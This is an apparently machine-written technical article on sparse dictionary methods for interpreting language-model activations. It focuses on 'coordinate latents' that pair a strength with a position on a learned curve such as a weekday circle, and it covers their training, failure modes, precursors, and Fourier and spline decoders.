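# Sparse dictionary latents that encode a position on a learned curve

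## Sparse dictionaries and features that vary along a curve

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a neural network. It describes that state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. In most dictionaries, each part is a fixed direction with an adjustable strength, which suits a concept that is present to some degree. Some concepts also take a value, such as a year, a colour or a day of the week. For these, a dictionary can use a coordinate latent, a part that has a position on a curve as well as a strength. A learned map turns the position into a vector.

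### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of d numbers called an activation vector, where d is fixed and often in the thousands. We can treat this vector as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Individual entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things.

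Directions have proved easier to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces much of the hypothesis's appeal to a regularity in the word vectors of early language models. In these models, "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so adding a single gender vector to "king" gives roughly "queen". The regularity doesn't always hold, and GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey also distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are.

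A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may track many more concepts than that. Its directions then have to overlap, which is called superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Measuring the vector along each direction and discarding negative readings recovers a concept exactly if it is the only one active, but if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero and the information is lost. Overlapping directions are therefore workable when few concepts are active at once.

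### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a stock of directions from unlabelled activation vectors. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, one for each learned unit, or latent. Its decoder turns those numbers back into x̂, an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W is an n-by-d matrix of learned weights, b is a list of n learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. D is a d-by-n matrix whose i-th column, Dᵢ, is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. By convention, Dᵢ has length one. The vector c is a learned constant added to every reconstruction. The strength of latent i is zᵢ, which is zero when the latent is off. Researchers usually choose n to be far larger than d.

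Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this loss small, on average, over a large set of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The columns of D need a fixed length because otherwise doubling the length of every column and halving every strength would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

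In an invented example, d = 3 and there are two latents. Latent 1 has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 2 has direction (0, 0, 1). At strength 5, latent 1 contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). At strength 2.5, it contributes (1.5, 2, 0). If latent 1 is on at strength 5, latent 2 is on at strength 2, and c is zero, the sum is (3, 4, 2). If the activation vector is also (3, 4, 2), the error is zero, and with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. Switching latent 2 off would reduce the second term of the loss by 0.2 but increase the first by 4.

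Both are flat latents, with one fixed direction and one number each. Latent 1's contribution always lies on the ray from the origin through (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Dictionaries of flat latents have grown very large. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents, about 12 million of them live, on activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The same project found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength steered the model's text towards the bridge. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it is an open question whether each unit matches something the network itself uses.

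The design of an SAE also limits what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed this for encoders. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. The decoder adds another limit, since each latent contributes only along one ray.

### Values that do not fit on one direction

The day of the week fits that assumption poorly. Suppose one flat latent represented all seven days, with strength running from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends of the scale, even though they are adjacent days. Strength also already records how much of the concept is present, so a strength of 3 could mean a clear Wednesday or a Sunday at less than half intensity. Seven separate latents would avoid both problems, but nothing in the design would link them or record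 their order.

A circle suits the week better because it puts Sunday next to Monday. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, each day is 0.87 from both of its neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found days and months in circular order when they grouped the latents of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

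Engels and colleagues give a test for whether a feature that spans a plane, such as a circle, is just two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis. An angle spread evenly around the unit circle is not reducible in either way. Its two coordinates are not independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and they do occur together, because both are non-zero almost everywhere on the circle.

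Whether such a feature contradicts the linear picture depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated two claims that earlier work had conflated, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. A circle violates only the first claim, because scaling any point on it gives a ray with a fixed meaning, such as Tuesday, at varying intensity. A circular feature is then something like a continuous family of one-dimensional features. Olah suggested that continuity is the reason to treat the family as a single object, and that a network placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of continuity.

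That evidence is weak for weekdays. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the ring, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart. Activations from ordinary web text also left the gaps between days empty. The model seems to treat the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Years and character counts, with a hundred or more values each, fill in far more of their curves.

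### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

A curve or surface in activation space has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the shape occupies in the surrounding space. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) defines both for recordings of brain cells, and the same definitions apply to activation space.

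The points of a flat circle are (cos θ, sin θ). One angle θ specifies each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, and the circle lies in a plane but not in a line, so the embedding dimension is 2. A helix has the shape of a spiral staircase, and the points of one helix are (cos t, sin t, t/10). A single number t still specifies each point, but no plane contains the curve, so the embedding dimension is 3. Viewed along its axis, this helix looks like a circle, and the points at t = 0 and t = 2π appear to coincide although they are 0.63 apart.

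Language models contain shapes of this sort. Engels and colleagues note that the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from below. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes another case, the count of characters towards a line break. Between 20 and 150 characters, a model's activations followed an idealised helix with an R² of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between 20 and 300 characters, the R² fell to 0.18. This helix was matched to one labelled quantity, and its form held over only part of the range.

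*Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines the embedding dimension of an exact shape as the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all of it. Noise in real data scatters points into every dimension, which makes that definition useless. Jazayeri and Ostojic instead count the dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, commonly 80%.

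*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that a network may use three or more dimensions to represent one number because of what this lets later layers compute. Every layer takes weighted sums of the entries of an activation vector, and the way a curve bends determines which functions of position those sums can produce. If a value z between 0 and 1 is represented along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If the curve passes through the points (z, z²), a weighted sum can produce 4z − 4z², which picks out middle values because it is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Higher powers of z need further dimensions. Olah had suspected something similar, that the small wiggles that look like noise in a flat plot may give a curve the right distances between its points.

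### Topology and geometry

Bending a curve changes its geometry (its lengths, angles and distances) but not its topology, which is how its points connect. An interval has two ends, and removing any point between them splits it in two, whereas a circle has no ends and stays in one piece if any one point is removed. A finite helix is therefore topologically an interval, even though it looks round from one end, and a dented loop is still a circle. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because it has two independent angles, which could naturally represent time of day and time of year.

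Shapes with the same topology can span different numbers of dimensions. A doughnut's surface spans three, while the torus with points (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β) spans four. If the two angles in the four-dimensional version are statistically independent, Engels and colleagues' test splits it into two circles.

Modell and colleagues assume that a concept's possible values form a closed and bounded set, and that each value corresponds continuously to exactly one vector direction. It follows that the values and the directions have the same topology. They checked this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, using the part of each activation that a group of flat SAE latents reconstructs. The points form one curve that bends through all three plotted dimensions, and their order along it has a rank correlation above 0.99 with calendar order. The rings for days and months in Mistral 7B look tidy in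 two dimensions but also bend through a third. In these cases the topology is roughly what one would expect, but the geometry is much less regular than a straight line or a perfect circle.

### Activations as sums of points on shapes

An activation vector carries several concepts at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe it as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes:

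x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with i running over the active set S

The collection of shapes is large, and S contains the few that are active on a given input. For each shape i in S, mᵢ is a point on the shape, such as an angle on a circle, and fᵢ maps that point to a vector of d numbers in activation space.

Suppose shape 1 is a circle of radius 2 in the first two of three dimensions, representing the day of the week, and shape 2 is a ray along the third, representing formal language. Monday, at angle zero, in a text of formality 3 gives (2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (2, 0, 3). Wednesday, two sevenths of the way round, in a text of the same formality gives (−0.45, 1.95, 3). Both shapes are active each time, and only the position on the circle changes. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Structuring Sparsity* that recovering such a sum poses two problems, finding which shapes are present and finding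 where on each one the activation lies, and that a sparsity penalty should apply only to the choice of shapes.

Latents are flat when every shape is a ray. Each point on a ray is given by its distance mᵢ from the origin, so the map is fᵢ(mᵢ) = mᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ is a fixed direction. The sum becomes Σ mᵢDᵢ, which is the SAE decoder Dz without the constant c, with the distances as strengths. Modell and colleagues write the general case with strength as a separate factor. Each active concept contributes ρv, where the non-negative number ρ measures how present the concept is, and v is a unit vector that may depend on the concept's value or, for a flat latent, stays constant.

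Superposition here applies to whole shapes. A shape with embedding dimension k spans k dimensions, and once the embedding dimensions of all the shapes add up to more than d, some of the spaces they span must overlap. Fel and colleagues therefore expect training to keep embedding dimensions small. A shape with a low intrinsic dimension can still have a high embedding dimension, since a curve with one coordinate can wind through many dimensions.

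Nobody has shown that real activations obey this model exactly. Bhalla and colleagues offer it as an abstraction precise enough to reason about, and they first tested it on synthetic sums of circles, tori, helices, line segments and four other shapes. They think even the term "manifold", which mathematicians use for smooth shapes of this kind, partly expresses a hope about what networks contain.

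A coordinate latent replaces the single direction of a flat latent with a learned curve or surface, and outputs both a position on that shape and a strength. One coordinate latent can therefore represent any day of the week at any intensity.

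## A latent with a strength and a position

A dictionary of n coordinate latents approximates an activation vector x as

x̂ = c + a₁γ₁(t₁) + a₂γ₂(t₂) + … + aₙγₙ(tₙ)

The strength aᵢ of latent i is never negative, and only a few strengths are above zero on any one input. The position tᵢ is a point in a space that the designer chooses for latent i before training, usually a circle, an interval or a torus. The decoder curve γᵢ is a learned map from positions to vectors of d numbers. The constant c is learned, as in an SAE. A flat latent is the special case where γᵢ(t) is the same vector for every t.

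The earlier example of weekdays and formality fits this form if the weekday circle has radius 1 and the latent has strength 2. Wednesday in a text of formality 3 is still (−0.45, 1.95, 3). Moving the position to five sevenths of the way around the circle gives Saturday, (−0.45, −1.95, 3). Keeping the position at Wednesday and halving the strength gives (−0.22, 0.97, 3).

A coordinate latent can contribute any vector on a ray from the origin through a point on its curve. Together these rays form a cone, which is a two-dimensional surface even if the curve spans ten dimensions, because one number sets the strength and another sets the position. In the block-sparse featurizers that Fel and colleagues trained on vision models, each unit is instead a block of b directions with b coefficients, so it can produce any vector in a flat b-dimensional space.

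For a flat circle centred on the origin, the two designs are equivalent. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, then a(cos t)u + a(sin t)v reaches every vector in their plane, and a and t are polar coordinates. The designs differ once the curve leaves that plane. A block needs five directions to contain a curve that spans five dimensions, and it can then produce many vectors far from the curve.

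### Why the penalty falls on strength

The training loss has the same form as for an SAE:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The loss has no penalty on t because a position of zero is just a point on the curve, such as Monday, whereas a strength of zero means that the concept is absent. Adding a penalty of μ|t| to a squared position error (t − t*)², where t* is the correct position, would move the minimum from t* to a point μ/2 closer to zero. This would shift the other days towards Monday without switching off any latents.

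Fel and colleagues derive the same split from probabilities. They assume that a block is off with probability 1 − π, and that when it is on, its coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V. The most probable code then minimises half the squared error plus a fixed charge for each active block:

λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The location inside the ball doesn't appear because the assumed probability is the same everywhere. With σ² = 0.01 and V = 1, the charge is 0.046 for a block that is active on 1% of inputs and 0.069 for one active on 0.1%, so a rarer block has to remove more error to be worth switching on. The argument also applies to coordinate latents if all positions are equally likely beforehand. If they are not, as with years in ordinary text, it would add a term that pulls ambiguous inputs towards common years. The sum of strengths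 in L replaces the fixed charge and is easier to minimise because it changes gradually.

Using blocks also reduces the number of bits needed to transmit a code. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has two directions and we treat each direction as a separate latent, choosing 20 active latents out of 2,000 takes about 158 bits. Both codes also need 20 coefficients.

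### The encoder

The encoder can compute the strength with the same gate as a flat latent, aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where wᵢ is a list of d learned weights and bᵢ is a learned offset. It can also keep only the k largest strengths, as a TopK SAE does.

For a position on a circle, the encoder computes two more weighted sums of x, which we can call u and v, and divides both by their joint length:

(cos t, sin t) = (u, v) / √(u² + v²)

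If u = 3 and v = 4, the length is 5, the normalised pair is (0.6, 0.8) and the angle is about 53 degrees. The angle comes from a two-argument arctangent, which takes u and v separately, because the ordinary arctangent of v/u gives the same answer for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions. The angle is undefined when u and v are both zero.

The length √(u² + v²) can serve as the strength, which is how block-sparse featurizers select their blocks. A separate gate needs another d weights per latent, but it lets the latent stay off when an unrelated concept produces a large u or v.

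Unrelated concepts also disturb the position. Suppose another concept adds 1 to u. The pair (3, 4) becomes (4, 4), and the angle falls from 53 to 45 degrees. If the latent is ten times weaker, (0.3, 0.4) becomes (1.3, 0.4), and the angle falls from 53 to 17 degrees. Positions at low strength are therefore much less reliable, even when the gate is right.

For an interval, the encoder maps one weighted sum s to a value between 0 and 1, for example with t = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of this function is 0.25 at s = 0 but only 0.007 at s = 5, so an input that starts near an end of the interval moves away from it slowly during training. For a torus, the encoder computes two pairs of numbers and normalises each pair to get two angles, and γ is a function of both.

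A circle needs two outputs because a single continuous output s(θ) cannot give every angle a different value. Let g(θ) = s(θ) − s(θ + 180°), the difference between the outputs for opposite angles. Adding 180° to θ swaps the two terms and flips the sign of g, so g must be zero somewhere in between, where two opposite angles have the same output. If s represented the time of day, some time would have the same output as the time twelve hours later. Avoiding this requires a jump, such as the drop from 360 to 0 degrees. A network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope, so it may output 180 degrees for an input halfway between 359 and 1 degrees.

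This problem also arises in computer vision. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) compares several outputs for networks that predict the rotation of a photograph. One is the normalised pair above. Another has three outputs, cos θ, cos(θ + 120°) and cos(θ + 240°), which also vary smoothly around the full circle. The angle is minus the two-argument arctangent of two weighted sums of these outputs. The first sum uses the sines of 0°, 120° and 240° as weights, and the second uses their cosines. At 90°, the outputs are 0, −0.87 and 0.87, and the sums are −1.5 and 0. Their arctangent is −90°, so the recovered angle is 90°.

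A jump does no harm where there are no data. Gupta and colleagues found empty gaps between the days of the week in web text, so a single number that jumps between Sunday and Monday could in principle separate all seven days, but it would not keep Sunday and Monday next to each other.

### What the data cannot fix

The reconstruction depends only on the product aγ(t), so multiplying the strength a by a positive constant and dividing the curve γ by the same constant leaves it unchanged. The strengths and decoder columns of an SAE can be rescaled in the same way. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, list the usual remedies: penalise the size of the decoder weights, fix their length, or keep only the k largest strengths.

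The length of γ(t) can be fixed at every position or only on average over the curve. If γ(t) has length one at every position, the strength is the length of the latent's contribution, and strengths at different positions are comparable. This matches Modell and colleagues' description of a concept as a non-negative number times a unit vector. However, if the network's vectors for Sunday are shorter than those for Wednesday, a fully present Sunday will have a lower strength than a fully present Wednesday. Fixing only the average length lets the curve represent that difference, but training can then reduce the total penalty by lengthening γ(t) at common positions and shortening it at rare ones.

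Positions have several freedoms of their own. In each row below, the encoder and the decoder curve change together and x̂ stays the same.

| What is free | A change that leaves x̂ the same | A convention that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on a circle | Add the same angle to every position | Put a chosen value, such as Monday, at zero |
| Direction of travel | Replace t with −t on a circle, or with 1 − t on an interval from 0 to 1 | Choose which way is forwards, such as Monday to Tuesday |
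| Speed along the curve | Stretch some parts of the scale and compress others | Make equal steps in t cover equal lengths of curve, or equal shares of the data |
| The pair of angles on a torus | Replace (α, β) with (α + β, β) | Choose the pair that gives the simplest decoder surface |

The choice of speed can change a position considerably. Suppose half of all mentions of years fall on the last tenth of a curve. Those mentions have positions from 0.9 to 1 if equal steps in position cover equal lengths of the curve, but from 0.5 to 1 if equal steps cover equal shares of the data. Comparing positions between two trained dictionaries therefore requires using the same convention in both and aligning their zero points and directions.

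On a torus, even statistical independence may not determine which two angles to use. If α and β are independent and evenly spread around their circles, so are α + β and β. A latent for time of day and time of year could therefore correctly encode the sum of the two angles as one of its coordinates.

A penalty can set a latent's scale by convention. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to its latent numbers and penalises them for departing from a standard bell curve. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, shows that shifting or linearly stretching those numbers changes the penalty but not the reconstruction, because the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first layer absorb the change. In the simplest case, an ideally trained VAE settles where the latent numbers have mean zero and variance one, which fixes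 their scale but doesn't give them a physical meaning.

### Fitting the curve

One way to fit a decoder curve is to alternate between positions and curve. Trevor Hastie and Werner Stuetzle introduced the method in *Principal Curves* (1989), for a single curve through a cloud of points. They call a curve principal if each of its points is the average of the data that lie nearest to it:

γ(t) = E[x | t(x) = t]

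Here t(x) is the position of the point on the curve nearest to x. Their procedure starts with the straight line along which the data vary most. It then finds the nearest position on the curve for each data point, replaces the curve with a smoothed average of the data at each position, and repeats both steps until the average distance between the data and the curve stops falling.

A coordinate latent also has a strength, which changes both steps slightly. Let r be what remains of x after subtracting c and the contributions of all the other active latents, and let γ have length one everywhere. For a fixed position, the loss is smallest at

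a = r·γ(t) − λ/2

or at zero if this is negative. Substituting this back into the loss shows that the best position is the one where r·γ(t) is largest. For the unit weekday circle, if r = (−0.4, 1.9, 0) and λ = 0.1, the best position is 101.9 degrees, close to Wednesday at 102.9, and the strength is 1.89. In the other step, the positions and strengths stay fixed, and least squares gives the new curve at t as Σar/Σa², summed over examples near t. Stronger examples count for more. The new vector then needs rescaling to length one.

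Smoothing biases the curve inward, because the average of points along an arc lies inside the arc. A circle smoothed over half a radian on either side of each point shrinks to 96% of its radius. A narrower window reduces the shrinkage but leaves more noise in the curve.

The alternating method is slow for a large dictionary because it searches over positions for each candidate latent on every activation vector. Gradient descent avoids this search by training the curve parameters together with an encoder that outputs positions directly. However, the reconstruction changes with position at the rate aγ′(t), where a is the latent's strength and γ′(t) is the rate at which the curve moves at t. Because this rate is proportional to a, an example provides little training signal about position when the latent is weakly active and none when it is inactive.

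### How fitting goes wrong

Both methods can settle on a poor solution in which the curve folds back on itself, so that two distant positions decode to nearly the same vector. A small change in the activation vector can then move the position from one branch to the other. The reconstruction error may still be low, so detecting the fold requires comparing distances between positions with distances between decoded vectors.

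Training also never corrects the parts of the curve where no examples fall, so their shape depends on the curve's initialization and any smoothness built into it. Kalinin makes the related point that a VAE's continuous decoder gives nearby outputs at nearby latent points, but that those outputs need not occur in the data. A smooth line between Monday and Tuesday is therefore not evidence that the network represents anything between them. Plotting only the positions that real inputs occupy avoids suggesting that it does.

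An encoder can also fail on a circle by going round the wrong number of times. As a value goes once round its own circle, the encoder's position should also go once round, in either direction. The net number of turns is called the winding number, so it should be 1 or −1. If it is 0, the position moves forwards and comes back, so different values share a position. If it is 2, opposite values share a position. At equal strength, the best single vector for two opposite points on a flat ring is their average, the ring's centre.

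Small continuous changes to the encoder cannot repair this, because the winding number is a whole number and cannot change gradually. Suppose the data lie on a unit circle at angle θ, and the encoder computes u = cos θ + 2 and v = sin θ. As θ goes around the circle once, the position only moves between −30 and 30 degrees, so the winding number is 0. Reducing the offset from 2 to 0 would correct the winding number, but at an offset of exactly 1 the encoder outputs (0, 0) for θ = 180°, and that input has no position. Training takes finite steps, so it can get past an offset of 1, but the loss may not push the offset toward 0.

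A winding number of 2 can arise when a ring bends through several planes. Fel and colleagues found one block in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that represents the orientation of curved lines. They split its variation into harmonics (sine and cosine pairs that complete a whole number of cycles). The first harmonic accounts for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%. If an encoder took u and v from the plane of the second harmonic, the point (u, v) would circle the origin twice for each full turn of the line, so the encoder could not distinguish a line from the same line turned by 180 degrees.

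When a variable takes only a few separate values, a wrong winding number may not increase the loss. If the position moves two sevenths of a turn per day, each day still gets its own position, in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A flexible enough curve can pass through the days in that order and reconstruct each one perfectly. Limiting how sharply the curve can bend makes the loss lower for the calendar order than for this one.

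Latents can also compete for the same shape. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained flat blocks of three directions on synthetic sums of 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, and some of the shapes ended up split between two blocks. In 83 such pairs, both blocks began to specialise in the same shape at about the third pass through the data, overlapped for a while, and then became nearly perpendicular, each supplying variation that the other missed. Preventing overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

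They had less success mixing blocks of one, two and three directions. The best assignment of shapes to blocks would have given a lower loss than equal blocks, but training didn't reach it. The larger blocks tended to have larger strengths and took up most of the TopK selection, while dividing by the expected size favoured single directions instead. Once a block had learned a shape, gradient descent could not move that shape to another block, because any move raised the loss for a long time. A dictionary that mixes flat latents with circles and tori could well have the same problem.

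### Earlier models

The separation of strength from position is older than its use on language models. In *Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies* (2012), Charles Cadieu and Bruno Olshausen described each frame of a film as a sparse sum of learned patterns:

frame = Σ aᵢ(cos φᵢ Aᵢ + sin φᵢ Bᵢ) + noise

The learned images Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the real and imaginary parts of one complex pattern. The amplitude aᵢ is a strength, and the phase φᵢ is a position on a circle. Penalties favor sparse amplitudes that change slowly from frame to frame, but do not constrain the phase. The learned pairs resemble edges a quarter of a cycle apart, so advancing the phase slides an edge across the image. The model is a sparse dictionary of coordinate latents with flat circles, trained on films.

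Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Sida Wang used positions in a plane in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011). Each unit, which they call a capsule, outputs a probability pᵢ that its pattern is present and a pair of coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ). Training uses pairs of images that differ by a known shift (Δx, Δy), and the network predicts the second image from the first:

prediction = Σ pᵢgᵢ(xᵢ + Δx, yᵢ + Δy)

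Each gᵢ is a small learned network that defines a curved decoder surface. The known shift also determines the coordinates' directions and speed, leaving only their zero point free. Text rarely comes in pairs with a known shift, but a researcher can construct them by replacing one day or year with another.

Chaitanya Ekanadham, Daniel Tranchina and Eero Simoncelli worked on signals made of a known waveform g that recurs at unknown times, such as the electrical spikes of a neuron. The signal at time s is Σ aⱼg(s − τⱼ), where τⱼ is the time of spike j. The usual approach places copies of g on a grid of times and selects a few, which is a form of tiling. *Recovery of Sparse Translation-Invariant Signals with Continuous Basis Pursuit* (2011) replaces each copy with a short arc that covers all the shifts around one grid point:

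g(s − τ) ≈ C(s) + ρ cos(2ωτ/Δ)U(s) + ρ sin(2ωτ/Δ)V(s)

Δ is the grid spacing. Fitting a circle through three shifted copies of g gives the functions C, U and V, the radius ρ and the angle ω. The sparsity penalty applies only to the amplitude, and a constraint keeps the coefficients of U and V near the arc. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. This guarantee no longer holds when the dictionary has to learn the curve γ instead of being given it.

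The phase autoencoder, a more recent relative, applies to systems that repeat a cycle. Yawata, Sakuma and colleagues (2025), in *Phase autoencoder for rapid data-driven synchronization of rhythmic spatiotemporal patterns*, trained it on simulated oscillating spots and spiral waves. The encoder normalises two of its outputs so that Y₀² + Y₁² = 1, and the position is the angle of the pair, arctan(Y₁/Y₀). Besides the reconstruction error, the loss includes a term that makes the pair rotate at constant speed:

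Y₀(s + Δs) = Y₀(s) cos ωΔs − Y₁(s) sin ωΔs

Y₁(s + Δs) = Y₀(s) sin ωΔs + Y₁(s) cos ωΔs

In these equations s is time and ω is a learned frequency. Equal steps in position therefore take equal times, which fixes the speed along the curve. The model also outputs amplitudes, which measure how far the system is from its cycle and decay to zero as it returns. A coordinate latent's strength is instead zero when the concept is absent. The phase autoencoder has only one cycle, so it doesn't need to identify which of many curves are active.

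Two designs use a learned curved decoder without the sparse sum. *Knowledge as Orbit* (2026) stores a set of images as evenly spaced positions on one cycle and trains a decoder to turn each position into its image. The positions are assigned in advance, so there is no encoder. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) trains an encoder and a curve for one labelled attribute at a time in a text-to-image model. On new images, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes in average activation was 0.88 for hair curliness, the attribute where the curve had its largest advantage over a straight direction.

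### Dictionaries trained on language models

No published dictionary trained on a language model appears to give each latent a sparse strength, a position on a chosen space and its own learned curve, though several come close. Francel's *SMixAE: Towards Unsupervised Manifold Discovery in Language Models* (2026) uses units with more than one dimension. Fel and colleagues trained this design and others on synthetic sums of known shapes, and measured how much of each shape's variance a single unit recovered. SMixAE recovered 71%, compared with 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE and 93% to 97% for their own block-sparse featurizers. They raised SMixAE's figure to 85% by allowing negative coefficients and keeping only the k largest blocks. With non-negative coefficients, a block covers only a wedge of its space, so it cannot contain a whole circle around the origin.

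The same test shows why the sum in the definition matters. MFA, a method for language models by Shafran and colleagues, assumes that each activation vector comes from one region, and its weights represent uncertainty about which one. It recovered 38% of the variance when several shapes were present at once. When Fel and colleagues added the regions' contributions instead of averaging them, 88% was recovered.

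Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, also use blocks. Their encoder keeps the blocks with the largest strengths, and a penalty shrinks unneeded directions within each block so that the block's size can adapt to the concept. They prove that one sufficiently wide block can represent a multidimensional feature, and that the best solution recovers the space the feature spans. That space is flat, and the proof doesn't give a position along any curve inside it. The groups in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (November 2026), a design for image models, are also flat.

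Lu and colleagues trained VAEase, a sparse model with a curved decoder, on language model activations. VAEase is a VAE in which each latent number zⱼ has a noise level σⱼ that depends on the input. The decoder receives (1 − σⱼ)zⱼ, which is close to zero when the noise level is near 1 and close to zⱼ when it is near 0. The noise level therefore acts as a gate, and zⱼ can act as a coordinate. But a single deep network decodes all the latent numbers together, so the contribution of one can depend on the others. The output is therefore not a sum of separate curves, and the design does not assign a circle or a torus to a particular concept.

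In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that flat latents helped them discover how a model counts characters, but split the mechanism into many small pieces. They describe the extra pieces as a complexity tax, which they reduce by describing the mechanism in terms of a curve, and they call for dictionary methods that find such shapes without labels. Until such methods exist, Bhalla and colleagues think the best option is to group the latents of a trained SAE, though they consider this unreliable because many latents respond to more than one concept.

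## Decoding the position with a Fourier series or a spline

The decoder curve γ can take any trainable form. Two standard choices are a Fourier series, which adds up waves that run around the whole circle, and a spline, which joins short polynomial pieces. They differ in how many directions a latent occupies and in the curve's shape between values that occur in the data. The simplest Fourier decoder covers a plane, so a coordinate latent needs more than this decoder to differ from existing designs.

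### The Fourier decoder

For a position t on a circle, the Fourier decoder is

γ(t) = p + Σ (uₖ cos kt + vₖ sin kt), with k running from 1 to K

The offset p and the pairs uₖ and vₖ are learned vectors of d numbers. The offset is specific to this latent and scales with its strength, whereas the dictionary's constant c appears in every reconstruction. Each pair forms one harmonic, which traces an ellipse in the plane of uₖ and vₖ k times while t goes around once.

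The decoder has 2K + 1 vectors. *Extension of Chebfun to Periodic Functions* (Wright, Javed and colleagues, 2015) points out that this count is always odd, because every harmonic has both a sine and a cosine. With K = 3 and d = 4,096, one latent has 28,672 decoder parameters, compared with 4,096 for a flat latent. A dictionary of 100,000 such latents would have about 2.9 billion instead of 0.4 billion.

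The curve is closed regardless of training, because adding 2π to t adds k full turns to kt, which returns every term to its starting value. It also lies in the span of its vectors, which has at most 2K + 1 dimensions, so a decoder with K = 2 can follow a ring that spans five dimensions but not one that spans ten.

The average squared length of γ(t) over the circle is

‖p‖² + ½ Σ (‖uₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²)

Dividing every vector by the square root of this sum sets the average squared length to one. Dividing γ(t) by its own length at each t sets the length to one at every position. This second method changes the curve but not the rays through it, so the latent can still make the same contributions.

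### The spline decoder

A spline decoder is a weighted sum of learned control vectors:

γ(t) = Σ Bⱼ(t)qⱼ, with j running from 1 to m

Each Bⱼ is a fixed bump made of cubic pieces that meet at points called knots, and qⱼ is the control vector for that bump. With equally spaced knots, only four bumps are non-zero at any position. If t is a fraction s of the way from one knot to the next, their weights are

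(1 − s)³/6, (3s³ − 6s² + 4)/6, (−3s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1)/6, s³/6

The weights always add up to one. At a knot, where s = 0, they are 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 and 0, so the curve passes near the control vectors rather than through them. For example, if seven control vectors are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, the curve has a radius of 0.87 at the knots. Training can compensate by placing the control vectors further out.

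In the periodic form, the list of control vectors wraps around, so the last pieces of the curve reuse the first vectors. The value, slope and second derivative then match where the curve closes. A periodic curve with m pieces needs m control vectors. The open form, used for an interval, does not wrap and needs m + 3.

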